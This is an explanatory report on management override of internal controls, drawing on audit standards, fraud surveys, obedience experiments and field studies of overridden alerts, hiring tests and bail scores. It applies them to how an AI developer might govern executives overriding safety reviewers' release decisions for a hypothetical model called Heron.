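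Auditing standards require auditors to presume that managers might override controls at every company they audit, however honest those managers seem. The US regulator of company auditors, the PCAOB, sets out the response in AS 2401. The international equivalent is ISA 240. ICAEW's *Addressing the risk of management override in an ISA (UK) audit* (2018), a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains the British version in force at the time. That version always treats override as a "significant" risk and requires three sets of tests. Auditors examine journal entries and other adjustments. They look for bias in managers' estimates, partly by comparing last year's estimates with what happened. They also check whether large, unusual transactions had a genuine business purpose. The 2025 revision of ISA 240 keeps the presumption and applies to financial years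 that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

WorldCom's entries closely match the guide's warning signs, which include round numbers, entries made after the accounts have closed, and entries with little or no explanation. WorldCom's staff entered exactly $334,000,000 on July 21, 2000, and $560,000,000 on July 17, 2001. An auditor who searched the ledger for round numbers would have had a good chance of finding these entries, but WorldCom refused the access needed for that search.

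The presumption also makes the tests easier to carry out, because the standard requires them every year and auditors don't have to explain why they are checking. If auditors examined the chief executive's adjustments only when they suspected fraud, each examination would amount to an accusation, and many auditors would avoid making one. The tests still have limits. ICAEW considers it virtually impossible for a company to have totally effective controls against override, and notes that auditors usually have to discuss the risk with the people who are in a position to commit the fraud.

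### How often investigators blame override

The broadest figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud means misusing an employer's resources for personal gain, so the cases range from stolen stock to falsified accounts.

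The examiners named a lack of controls as the main internal control weakness that contributed to the fraud in 33 percent of cases, an override of existing controls in 19 percent and a lack of management review in 18 percent. ACFE's *2024 Report to the Nations* (2024) also put override at 19 percent. If the examiners are right, someone overrode an existing control in roughly one fraud in five, and a better-designed control might not have prevented those frauds.

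Examiners chose override of controls as the main cause of 19 or 20 percent of frauds, whether the offender was an ordinary employee, a manager, or an owner or executive. One possible reason the share did not rise with seniority is that the category is wider than the auditors' term "management override", since a clerk who uses a colleague's password also gets around a control. Another is that examiners had to choose one main cause. For frauds by owners and executives, they chose "poor tone at the top" about as often as override, and the two can describe the same events. WorldCom would also have been hard to classify, because its executives overrode some controls and had never put others in place.

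Rank made a much clearer difference to the damage.

| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

The 2024 edition showed a similar gap, with median losses of $459,000 for owners and executives and $60,000 for employees. Senior people have access to larger sums, and fewer colleagues can question them. But part of the gap may come from how cases reach the survey. A company might deal quietly with a small fraud by an executive and call in an examiner only for a large one, which would raise the median for executives.

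ACFE also found that the median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more colluded. Requiring a second signature works against a lone offender because someone else has to agree. It offers little protection if the second person is part of the scheme or, like several of WorldCom's accountants, signs because a superior wants it.

Frauds that misstate a company's accounts made up only 6 percent of the 2026 cases, but they are the most similar to the WorldCom fraud. In *Fraudulent Financial Reporting: 1998–2007* (2010), written for COSO, Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and Neal examined 347 cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had alleged that a public company falsified its accounts. The regulator named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89 percent of the cases, up from 83 percent in an earlier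 study of 1987 to 1997.

The COSO figure of 89 percent and the ACFE figure of 16 percent are compatible. Anyone with access to cash can steal it, but few people can change a whole company's accounts, and the regulator has reason to concentrate on those who signed them. Being named in an enforcement case also doesn't establish guilt, and many such cases settle without an admission. Most importantly, the 89 percent is the share of alleged frauds that involved a top executive, not the chance that a top executive will commit fraud, which is far lower.

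### Power, appointments and fraud

To find out what makes fraud more likely, researchers have to compare companies where it occurred with companies where it apparently did not. *Causes and Consequences of Earnings Manipulation* (Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney, 1996) matched 92 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of manipulating their earnings with similar companies that it had not accused. The accused companies were more likely to have a board dominated by managers and a chief executive who had founded the firm or also chaired the board. They were less likely to have an audit committee or a large outside shareholder.

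The comparison cannot prove that founders or weak boards cause fraud. The regulator might look harder at companies with weak boards, which would exaggerate the link. Or founders might be better at hiding fraud, which would make the link look weaker than it is. Beasley and colleagues later found no meaningful difference in board size, number of meetings or members' experience between fraud companies and similar companies without known fraud. By then most listed companies had adopted the recommended structures, so structure alone may no longer have separated good boards from bad ones. WorldCom's board also appeared to satisfy many of the checklists of its day.

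Finance chiefs can either carry out an override or refuse to. Feng, Ge, Luo and Shevlin found in *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (2011) that finance chiefs at companies that manipulated their accounts had no more to gain from a rising share price than those at similar companies, although they faced heavy legal penalties when caught. The chief executives of the manipulating companies had stronger share-based incentives and more power than their counterparts elsewhere. The researchers concluded that finance chiefs had mostly given in to pressure from their chief executives. They inferred this from the incentives, and the regulator's descriptions of individual cases supported it. It does not fit every finance chief, since Sullivan seems to have directed much of WorldCom's fraud himself. Pressure is easier to isolate in laboratory studies of obedience, where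 researchers can vary the orders people are given and hold everything else constant.

Chief executives also influence the people around them by choosing them. In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015), Khanna, Kim and Lu studied large numbers of US public companies. They measured the proportions of each company's top executives and of its directors who were appointed during the current chief executive's tenure. Where those proportions were higher, fraud was more likely and, once begun, less likely to be detected. Chief executives with more appointees were also less likely to lose their jobs when a fraud came out.

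Nobody can observe undetected fraud, so Khanna and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the chance of committing fraud and the chance of being caught, and their results depend on the model's assumptions. They found that other connections, such as having attended the same university, worked for the same employer or belonged to the same club, had no significant effect on fraud. This suggests that the appointment itself matters more than friendship or a shared background, perhaps because appointees feel indebted to the person who chose them or expect that person to decide their future. OpenAI's safety reviewers, whom the chief executive appoints for one-year terms, are in a similar position, although the study covered executives and directors, not technical reviewers.

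### Who finds fraud, and how much nobody finds

Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common source. More than half the tips came from employees. Organizations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 and took 11 months to discover the fraud, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Hotlines may not account for the whole difference, because organizations that have them tend to be larger and to have other controls. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor, which is of little use if the supervisor is following orders from the person responsible for the fraud.

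In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17 percent of the detections, the media and industry regulators for about 13 percent each, auditors for 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7 percent. People with a formal duty to look for fraud thus found less of it than people who came across it in their work.

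In 82 percent of the cases in which a whistleblowing employee's name became public, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or being given significantly different duties. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care, where US law gives whistleblowers part of what the government recovers, than in other industries. An employee who reports that an AI model was released against the reviewers' advice gets no such reward unless the release also broke a law that offers one.

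These figures cover only frauds that somebody found. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many remain hidden by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's former auditor. When Andersen went out of business in 2002, all its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists, investors and regulators were also suspicious of Andersen's former clients, so frauds at those companies were much more likely to come out than frauds elsewhere.

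Suppose, for illustration, that 9 percent of companies were committing fraud, both among Andersen's former clients and elsewhere. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients, but only 3 percent of other companies were caught, normal scrutiny must have been catching one fraud in three. The researchers estimated that same detection rate from the real data. They used it to calculate that about 10 percent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a margin of error from 7 to 14 percent.

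The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If a lax auditor had attracted dishonest clients, some of the difference would reflect more fraud rather than better detection, and the share that normally stays hidden would be smaller than two-thirds. The researchers argue that the clients were comparable to other companies before the collapse. Their estimate of hidden fraud could also be too low, because even intense scrutiny misses some frauds, so they present it as a minimum.

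### What carries over to release decisions

Fraud records, like the reported cases at AI developers, leave out harmless overrides, so they cannot show what share of overrides are harmful. For example, no fraud examiner would open a file on a finance chief who skipped a control to pay flood victims on time and told the board the next morning. The one-in-three detection rate does not apply to release gates either, because an AI model released too early may cause visible harm within days, or may cause none and leave nothing to detect.

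The size of the losses doesn't apply to release decisions either. Some of the research on motives applies only in part, because an executive who sincerely disagrees with Heron's reviewers has no false entry to hide. Khanna and colleagues' results are partly about concealment, which an open decision doesn't need. Appointees might still hesitate to contradict the chief executive who chose them, or he might have picked people who already agreed with him about risk. Both are plausible in an honest company, but a study of fraud can't establish either.

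The refusals at WorldCom apply more directly, because their failure did not depend on anyone lying. If an engineer declines to deploy Heron before its filters are fixed, a manager who believes in the launch can ask another engineer, just as WorldCom's managers turned to Vinson. A refusal is effective only if the person refusing controls something that nobody else can supply, such as one of two digital keys needed to release the model; otherwise someone else does the work, perhaps at a later date.

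Reporting lines matter in honest organizations too. Sullivan could steer internal audit because it answered mostly to him, and a well-meaning executive can do the same by deciding that reviewers' time would be better spent on another model. The executive can also leave the board badly informed without falsifying anything. A summary saying that the reviewers "raised some concerns, which we have addressed" may be sincere and still omit their finding that the filters do not hold. Directors who receive that finding directly from the reviewers do not have to rely on the executive's opinion. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor, whose warning also covers leaders who are merely forceful or busy, advises the governing body itself to make clear that controls apply to every official and employee.

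A developer could also adapt the auditors' presumption to release gates by having someone outside the decision examine every launch. Because the check would be routine, it would not imply that anyone had done wrong, and it would count sensible overrides as well as bad ones. Like annual audits, it would take staff time even when nothing had gone wrong. It would fail as Andersen's audits did if executives controlled which records the examiner could see.

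Relying on tips is harder when nobody has committed fraud. Cooper's auditors could point to entries that broke an accounting rule. An employee who thinks Heron's launch was reckless may have only a disagreement to report, especially if the developer's framework lets the chief executive reject the reviewers' advice. That employee has less legal protection than someone reporting a crime, and colleagues may reasonably see the complaint as an attempt to reopen a lost argument. A reporting channel for release decisions would therefore have to accept complaints about poor judgment as well as broken rules, and send them to directors who had the reviewers' evidence.

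## Experiments and surveys on pressure from superiors

Betty Vinson made false entries at WorldCom after some of her colleagues had refused to. One company's records cannot show how common either response is, so researchers have put accountants and students in invented situations in which a superior wants something improper. The results help predict how Heron's reviewers might behave if the chief executive, who decides their pay and reappointment, wanted a different finding.

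### Orders from a superior

In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Obedience Pressure and Perceived Responsibility on Management Accountants' Creation of Budgetary Slack* (Davis, DeZoort and Kopp, 2006), 77 management accountants recommended a budget. An immediate superior then pressed them to pad it, although company policy explicitly prohibited padding, and almost half did. Most participants considered padding unfair, unjust or contrary to their duties, so ignorance of the rule's purpose does not explain the result. Even if the 77 were typical of their profession, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

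Suppose each of Heron's three reviewers would also give in with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The chief executive would have an 87.5 percent chance (1 − (1/2)³) of getting approval if one signature is enough, but only a 12.5 percent chance ((1/2)³) if all three must sign. WorldCom's executives needed only one person to give in. A rule that every reviewer must sign would be far stronger, provided the reviewers decide independently.

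In *The impact of commitment and moral reasoning on auditors' responses to social influence pressure* (2001), Lord and DeZoort devised a case for comparing the effects of a superior's order and a colleague's example. In *Tekanan Pengaruh Sosial dalam Menjelaskan Hubungan Moral Reasoning terhadap Keputusan Auditor* (2007), Faisal used the case with 92 students on a professional accounting course in Indonesia, many of whom had probably already worked for audit firms.

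Each student played an auditor who had just taken over a client from a colleague. The auditor could not verify that equipment recorded at $2.5 million existed and proposed writing it off. The client's finance chief objected, threatened to change auditors, and wanted to spread the cost over five years, which would leave $2 million on the books after the first year. Faisal divided the students at random into three groups and asked what value they would sign off on.

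| Group | What else the students learned | Average value accepted | Students who accepted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | Nothing | $267,000 | 20 of 30 |
| Colleague's example | The previous auditor advised against any adjustment, since there had been none the year before | $1,405,000 | 1 of 30 |
| Superior's order | The partner in charge agreed that nothing supported the asset, but told them to do as the client wished in order to keep the client | $1,694,000 | 2 of 32 |

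Of the 32 students who received the order, 23 signed for exactly the $2 million that the client wanted. The order raised the average by about $1.4 million, a very large effect at roughly 2.3 times the typical spread of answers within the two groups. Faisal reports that this agrees with Lord and DeZoort's findings. The colleague's example had almost as large an effect, and the difference between the two pressured groups could be due to chance.

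If Heron's second reviewer signs partly because the first did, the chance that all three give in rises above 12.5 percent. The developer could reduce this effect by having each reviewer write down a finding before seeing anyone else's.

Faisal also scored the students on their moral reasoning, and the scores made no significant difference. Among those who received the order, the 18 higher scorers accepted $1.83 million on average and the 14 lower scorers $1.55 million. These groups were small, and Faisal suspected that some students had not fully understood the case, a doubt that would also apply to the main result. Still, the experiment gives a developer no reason to think that hiring people of good character will be enough to protect against pressure from superiors.

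### Requests and hints

A superior may not need to give an order to influence a subordinate. Bishop, DeZoort and Hermanson (2014), in *The effect of CEO social influence pressure on CFO financial reporting decisions*, recruited 69 finance chiefs of public companies. Each chose an adjustment to the recorded value of a company's inventory and could then revise it. In one group, the chief executive demanded a revision that would help the company meet its earnings target. In another, the chief executive only requested one. A third group faced no pressure.

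The demand and the request each made the finance chiefs significantly more willing to move their figure in the direction the chief executive preferred. The difference between the two was not significant, but if the groups were about equal in size, each had only about 23 members, so the experiment could have missed a somewhat stronger effect from the demand. The finding that a polite request can be enough fits the archival evidence that finance chiefs tend to yield to chief executives.

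The finance chiefs who received a request changed their figures, yet they did not report feeling more pressure than those who received none. Similarly, if Heron's chief executive asks the reviewers to take another look at their finding and they soften it, both the reviewers and the chief executive might sincerely say afterwards that there was no pressure. *Underestimating our influence over others' unethical behavior and decisions* (Bohns, Roghanizad and Xu, 2014) reports four studies in which people who suggested something unethical failed to recognize how uncomfortable the other person would feel about going against it.

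A rule against pressuring reviewers would therefore miss much of executives' influence, because neither side would notice a breach. Keeping the reviewers' dated first finding, every later version and the reason for each change would be more useful. Some changes would be improvements, since an executive who asks for a second look may have new evidence.

Pay can have a similar effect. In a laboratory experiment by d'Adda, Darai and Weber (2014), leaders used incentives as well as statements to encourage their followers to act dishonestly. If Heron's reviewers received a bonus for a launch before June, they would have a reason to soften their finding even if nobody asked them to.

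Finance chiefs with more accounting experience were less likely to revise their figures, perhaps because they were surer of the accounting or more secure in their careers. Bishop and colleagues could not assign experience at random, so they could not separate the two explanations. A developer that wanted experienced reviewers would have few to choose from, because companies have been judging safeguards on powerful AI models for only a few years.

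### Who feels responsible

People who go along with an improper instruction often hold someone else responsible. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Impact of Authority on Reporting Behavior, Rationalization and Affect* (Mayhew and Murphy, 2014), participants could gain money by misreporting their performance. More of them misreported when a "boss" instructed them to. Those who misreported on instruction justified it mainly by shifting responsibility, and they felt less bad about it than people who misreported on their own initiative. The researchers' analysis suggests that shifting responsibility partly explains why the instruction led to misreporting.

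In the budget experiment, too, the accountants who gave in felt less responsible than those who refused. That alone does not show that feeling less responsible led them to give in, because people may disclaim responsibility afterwards to excuse their decision. Nusarifa (2016) extended the work of Davis and colleagues in *Pengaruh Obedience Pressure terhadap Budgetary Slack dengan Perceived Responsibility sebagai Variabel Pemediasi* and concluded that felt responsibility accounted for part of the effect of a superior's order. If so, making employees feel fully responsible might weaken that effect but would probably not remove it.

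In a real company, the superior can disclaim responsibility as well. As Mayhew and Murphy recount, Scott Sullivan testified that Bernard Ebbers had told him "we have to hit the numbers." By that account, Ebbers demanded a result without mentioning a false entry. Sullivan could say he was following instructions, and Ebbers could say he had never asked for fraud. Similarly, a reviewer who softens the finding on Heron can reason that the chief executive makes the final decision, and the chief executive can later claim to have relied on the reviewers.

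An open release override makes this harder. The reviewers sign their finding unchanged, and the chief executive signs a separate decision to launch despite it, with reasons. This makes the reviewers responsible for the finding and the chief executive responsible for the launch. The chief executive can also launch without getting anyone to change the finding. If nobody could override the gate, an executive determined to launch would have a stronger motive to pressure the reviewers.

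There is some evidence that people behave better when they expect to account for what they do. In a laboratory experiment, Chong, Leong and Woodliff (2021), *The Effect of Accountability Pressure and Perceived Levels of Honesty on Budgetary Slack Creation*, studied subordinates who had private information they could use to pad a budget. Subordinates padded least when they were under pressure to account for their choices and most without that pressure. Accountability was also associated with a higher perceived level of honesty, which was associated with less padding.

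That experiment concerned people's own temptation to pad a budget, so it does not show what happens when a superior wants the padding. When a superior does, it could matter a great deal who will examine the decision. A reviewer who expects to explain the finding on Heron to the chief executive has a reason to write what the chief executive wants. An unsupported finding becomes the riskier choice if the reviewer expects to explain it to directors who have no stake in the launch date.

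Researchers could test this by repeating Lord and DeZoort's case with the partner's order and requiring some participants to sign a written reason. Half of those participants would expect the partner to read it, and half would expect an independent committee to. Without such a test, the case for written reasons rests partly on the record they leave for later investigators, which is useful even if they do not change anyone's behavior at the time.

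### From invented cases to real jobs

Participants in Faisal's experiment could not lose a real client or a promotion. They may have complied more often than they would at work because signing for an imaginary asset harmed no one, or less often because defying an imaginary partner carried no risk. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments offer some evidence that people comply even when they think the harm is more than trivial. His participants believed that they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. Mayhew and Murphy, who call the research controversial, report that more than 60 percent followed the authority figure's directions.

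AI safety reviewers could be more or less likely than accountants to give in to pressure. A policy explicitly prohibited padding the budget, whereas Heron's reviewers must judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, so they could give way in small steps and believe each step is justified. However, a sought-after AI specialist may find it easier than a junior auditor to refuse and, if necessary, work elsewhere.

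These experiments were also designed so that the superior was wrong. In Lord and DeZoort's case, the partner even agreed that nothing supported the asset. So the experiments can show how readily reviewers might give in but, like the fraud records, not whether releasing a model against their advice is a mistake.

Internal auditors, like safety reviewers, assess the work of the organization that employs them, and they face this kind of pressure with their own jobs at stake. Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, and Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus accounting professor, surveyed the heads of internal audit departments for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). They received 494 responses from North America and conducted follow-up interviews, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

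Miller defines political pressure as leaders' attempts to manipulate internal audit or its reports, either for personal benefit or to protect the organization. The second motive makes the survey more relevant to release decisions than most research on fraud, because an executive who wants to protect the company may not see the pressure as wrong.

Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7 percent of the chief audit executives surveyed had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding. It also reports that 49 percent had been told to stay away from high-risk areas, and 31.5 percent had been told to audit low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

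An instruction to stay away from a high-risk area would be especially hard to detect at an AI developer. If an executive told testers not to examine Heron's biological abilities, there would be no unfavorable finding to override and no changed document for an investigator to discover. A developer can guard against this by fixing the list of tests in advance and requiring testers to report any they did not run.

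Rittenberg told the Journal of Accountancy that ineffective audit committees were sometimes to blame, and that some auditors had faced company lawyers who wanted to protect an executive. Auditors also felt pressure to keep a finding from certain people, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. At a release gate, that would mean keeping the reviewers' objection from the directors who could reverse the decision.

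The survey doesn't show that more than half of all chief audit executives have been directed to change a finding. Miller and Rittenberg do not appear to have published a response rate, and people who had been pressured may have been more likely to answer. If only one in ten recipients returned the questionnaire, the roughly 270 who reported such a direction would be 5.5 percent of recipients, and the true share could be anywhere between 5.5 and 95.5 percent, depending on the experience of those who did not reply. Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, said that he would not call the pressure commonplace, but that it was "not that uncommon, either."

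Self-reports can also be inaccurate, because an auditor may remember a fair correction as an attempt at suppression, or may prefer not to mention having given in. The questions also covered only the instructions auditors had received, so the percentages do not show how many obeyed.

A larger survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) drew 14,518 respondents in 166 countries. The institute distributed the link through email lists, websites, newsletters and social media, so it could not know how many people had seen it. According to the magazine CFO, 23 percent said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a finding they believed to be valid, and another 11 percent preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who wrote the report, added the two figures to get a "pressure score" of 34 percent. That would be the true share only if everyone who declined to answer had experienced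 such pressure.

Accounting Today's *Internal auditors confront ethical pressures* reports that 29 percent of chief audit executives described occasional or frequent pressure, compared with 20 percent of staff. But 14 percent of staff declined to answer, compared with 5 percent of chief audit executives. If everyone who declined had faced pressure, the share would be 34 percent in both groups. Staff may therefore face as much pressure as chief audit executives and be more afraid to admit it. The global figure of 29 percent is well below the North American figure of nearly 55 percent. The wording may explain part of the gap, because the global question covered only findings that the auditor believed to be valid, while the North American one could also include reasonable corrections.

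Some auditors described reprisals, which included lost jobs, gossip, second-guessing and reduced contact with senior management, according to *Are internal auditors under pressure to suppress findings?*, a summary of the institute's research by the recruitment firm Barclay Simpson. Like the dismissals at OpenAI, such reprisals may make colleagues more cautious too.

The source of the pressure depended on rank. Chief audit executives most often named the chief executive (38 percent), while ordinary audit staff most often named their own department (44 percent). If the same pattern holds at AI developers, letting the head of safety report directly to the board would protect that person but not a junior tester whose own manager rewrites the result. The tester would also need a way to send the original finding to the board.

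## Field studies of whether overrides improve decisions

Some hospitals, employers and courts make thousands of decisions a year in which someone can override a rule, and they record both the override and what happened afterwards. These records are better evidence of how often people who override a rule turn out to be right than fraud cases and obedience experiments, which cannot show how often this happens.

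### Doctors and drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record. It may warn that the patient is allergic to the drug or needs a lower dose because of weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Researchers can later read the patient's chart and judge whether the override was appropriate.

Karen Nanji, an anesthesiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, led two large studies of whether prescribers' overrides of medication alerts were appropriate. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* examined 157,483 alerts. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, or 53 percent, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. Nanji's team judged 53 percent of those overrides appropriate. *Medication-related clinical decision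 support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers there overrode 73 percent of alerts about allergies, duplicate drugs and drug interactions. About 60 percent of all overrides in the study were appropriate.

The averages combine types of alert with very different results. The inpatient team approved of 98 percent of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5 percent of overrides of allergy alerts, but only 2.2 percent of overrides of alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. A doctor often knows that a patient has taken a drug safely before, even if it is on the patient's allergy list. The software may have the advantage on kidney alerts because it checks a laboratory result that the doctor might not have looked up.

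Inappropriate overrides of medication alerts appear to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, reviewed intensive care records and found seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides. In a later, larger study of patients in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, prescribers overrode 88.5 percent of 24,231 alerts. Two pharmacists independently applied preset criteria to a sample of 2,448 overrides and judged 82 percent appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' judgments, found 16.5 possible or definite adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

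Of the 56 events found, 52 were only possible effects of the drug, and many were abnormal heart tracings rather than symptoms. The study also did not measure what would have happened if the doctor had obeyed the alert. An agitated patient who did not receive a sedative might have come to harm too. The result therefore shows that reviewers can tell risky overrides from safer ones by reading the file, which is encouraging for after-the-fact review, but it does not show that patients would have done better if doctors had obeyed every alert.

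### How false alarms teach people to ignore a gate

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 drug orders are dangerous, and the software flags 90 percent of the dangerous orders and 10 percent of the safe ones. It will raise 90 real alarms and 990 false ones, so a doctor who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 11 times out of 12.

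Unimportant alerts may lead doctors to override important ones too, according to Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. Dismissing an alert saves time immediately, and usually nothing bad follows. If a doctor thinks careful reading is worth the time only when at least one alert in ten is important, adding unimportant alerts can push the share below that level, and the doctor then stops reading the important ones too.

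Real alert systems can be about as bad as the invented one. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that only 28 of the 382 alerts reviewed (7.3 percent) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher. Filtering out unimportant alerts helps only partly. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, prescribers still overrode 60 percent. The researchers sampled overrides by the 62 people who overrode most often and found 68 percent of the sampled overrides appropriate.

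Brigham and Women's Hospital replaced its own carefully adjusted alert system with a commercial one in 2015, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found that prescribers also overrode a larger share of the allergy and interaction alerts. They may have stopped reading the alerts, or the new alerts may have been less relevant, so that overriding them was more often the right decision.

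The intensive care study suggests that doctors learn which kinds of alert to trust. Prescribers overrode 97 percent of kidney alerts, many of which concerned patients whose kidneys were already recovering. They overrode about 2 percent of alerts about drugs considered unsafe for older patients, possibly because those alerts were the most specific to the patient, and 18 of those 21 overrides were wrong. Similarly, if reviewers at Heron's developer objected to every model over minor defects in the paperwork, executives would probably come to treat objections as routine, but they might still take a different and more reliable test seriously.

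*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of an emergency department, reports that residents, who are still in training, overrode 64 percent of alerts, while faculty, the senior doctors, overrode 56 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and other factors. A senior doctor gains little by overriding an alert, unlike an executive who overrides a safety gate to meet a launch date.

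### Managers who hired against a test

The hospital studies rely on reviewers' opinions of each override, but *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) used results. It studied 15 companies that had introduced an online test for applicants to a simple service job, comparable to data entry or call-center work. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), but managers could hire whomever they preferred. Training took weeks, and half the workers left within about 99 days, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed.

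The companies had introduced the test at different locations at different times, which let the researchers separate its effect from general trends. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer, so the test contained useful information. The researchers then examined whether managers who overrode it had additional knowledge.

Each time a manager hired someone, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who was not hired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. For example, a manager might have two jobs to fill and ten applicants, of whom five are rated green (the best), three yellow and two red (the worst). If she hires one green and one yellow, she makes four exceptions, because she passes over four greens for the yellow. The most she could have made is 16, by hiring both reds and passing over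 eight better applicants for each. Her exception rate is 4/16, or 25 percent, close to the study's average of 22 percent.

Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) had hires who stayed for 6 to 7 percent less time. Locations where managers made many exceptions also gained less from the test. These results suggest that managers did not make exceptions only when they had learned something useful in an interview, because then those who made more exceptions should have had better hires.

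Managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so the results may not reflect poor judgment. A manager might have had unusually weak green applicants, or hired a yellow because the greens had turned the job down. The data did not include refused offers. The researchers checked the first possibility by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer than that yellow, although this estimate is imprecise. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed 14 and 12 percent longer than that red, respectively. The main result also held where there were at least as many greens as jobs, which makes refusals a less likely explanation. At the companies that measured output, workers hired as exceptions were not noticeably more productive either.

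These results show that managers' exceptions were worse on average, though some may have been right. The job was simple, and the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that expert reviewers of scientific proposals add information that numerical measures miss. Judging whether Heron's filters will hold is closer to reviewing a scientific proposal than to hiring for data entry.

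### Judges who overrode a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in an American city, who decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. The law there lets judges consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Software scores that risk from facts such as age and criminal record and recommends release or detention. Across 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 18 percent of the recommendations. They released 54 percent of the defendants whom the software recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing.

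To compare the judges with the software, the researchers had to estimate how often detained defendants would have missed court or committed a new crime if released. The court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the rate of offending among those they released was close to the rate if everyone in that group were released. The researchers estimated that full-release rate for each score by extending the trend across stricter and more lenient judges to a release rate of 100 percent.

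They then compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared the judge's choices with releasing the 80 percent who had the lowest scores. The comparison therefore measured only how well the judge picked whom to release, not how lenient the judge was.

Defendants released by the judges missed court or were rearrested 2.4 percentage points more often than those the software would have released. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the software, and the other 10 percent beat it. Some 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random, although that estimate has a wide margin of error. The 2025 journal version reports the same shares. The results barely changed when the researchers weighted offenses by their cost to society, which they did in case the weaker judges cared more about violent crime than missed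 court dates.

The better judges seem to have used better information. They did not override less often than the weaker judges, and they had no more experience. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the software considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and they became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. An AI developer's executives could make the same mistake by holding back a safe model the week after a competitor's accident.

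A recommendation can influence people apart from the information it contains. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, which fits the idea that judges find some decisions less risky for themselves when they can point to the software. An executive could similarly point to a favorable finding from Heron's reviewers to justify a release, so a gate that passes unsafe models may be worse than no gate.

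### Exceptions that become routine

Hospitals limit which patient records each employee can open, but many let staff override the limit when they need a record urgently. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on these overrides. It concluded that staff used them too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to count as exceptions. NASA's managers similarly came to accept known dangers as normal.

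Nobody could realistically search the hospital's log for abuse, because it was enormous and staff had mostly chosen a preset reason or typed something uninformative. A nurse who looked up a neighbor out of curiosity would have been hard to distinguish from one treating a patient. The few informative reasons did show which kinds of access staff needed regularly. The hospital could have granted those through the normal rules and kept the exception for rarer cases.

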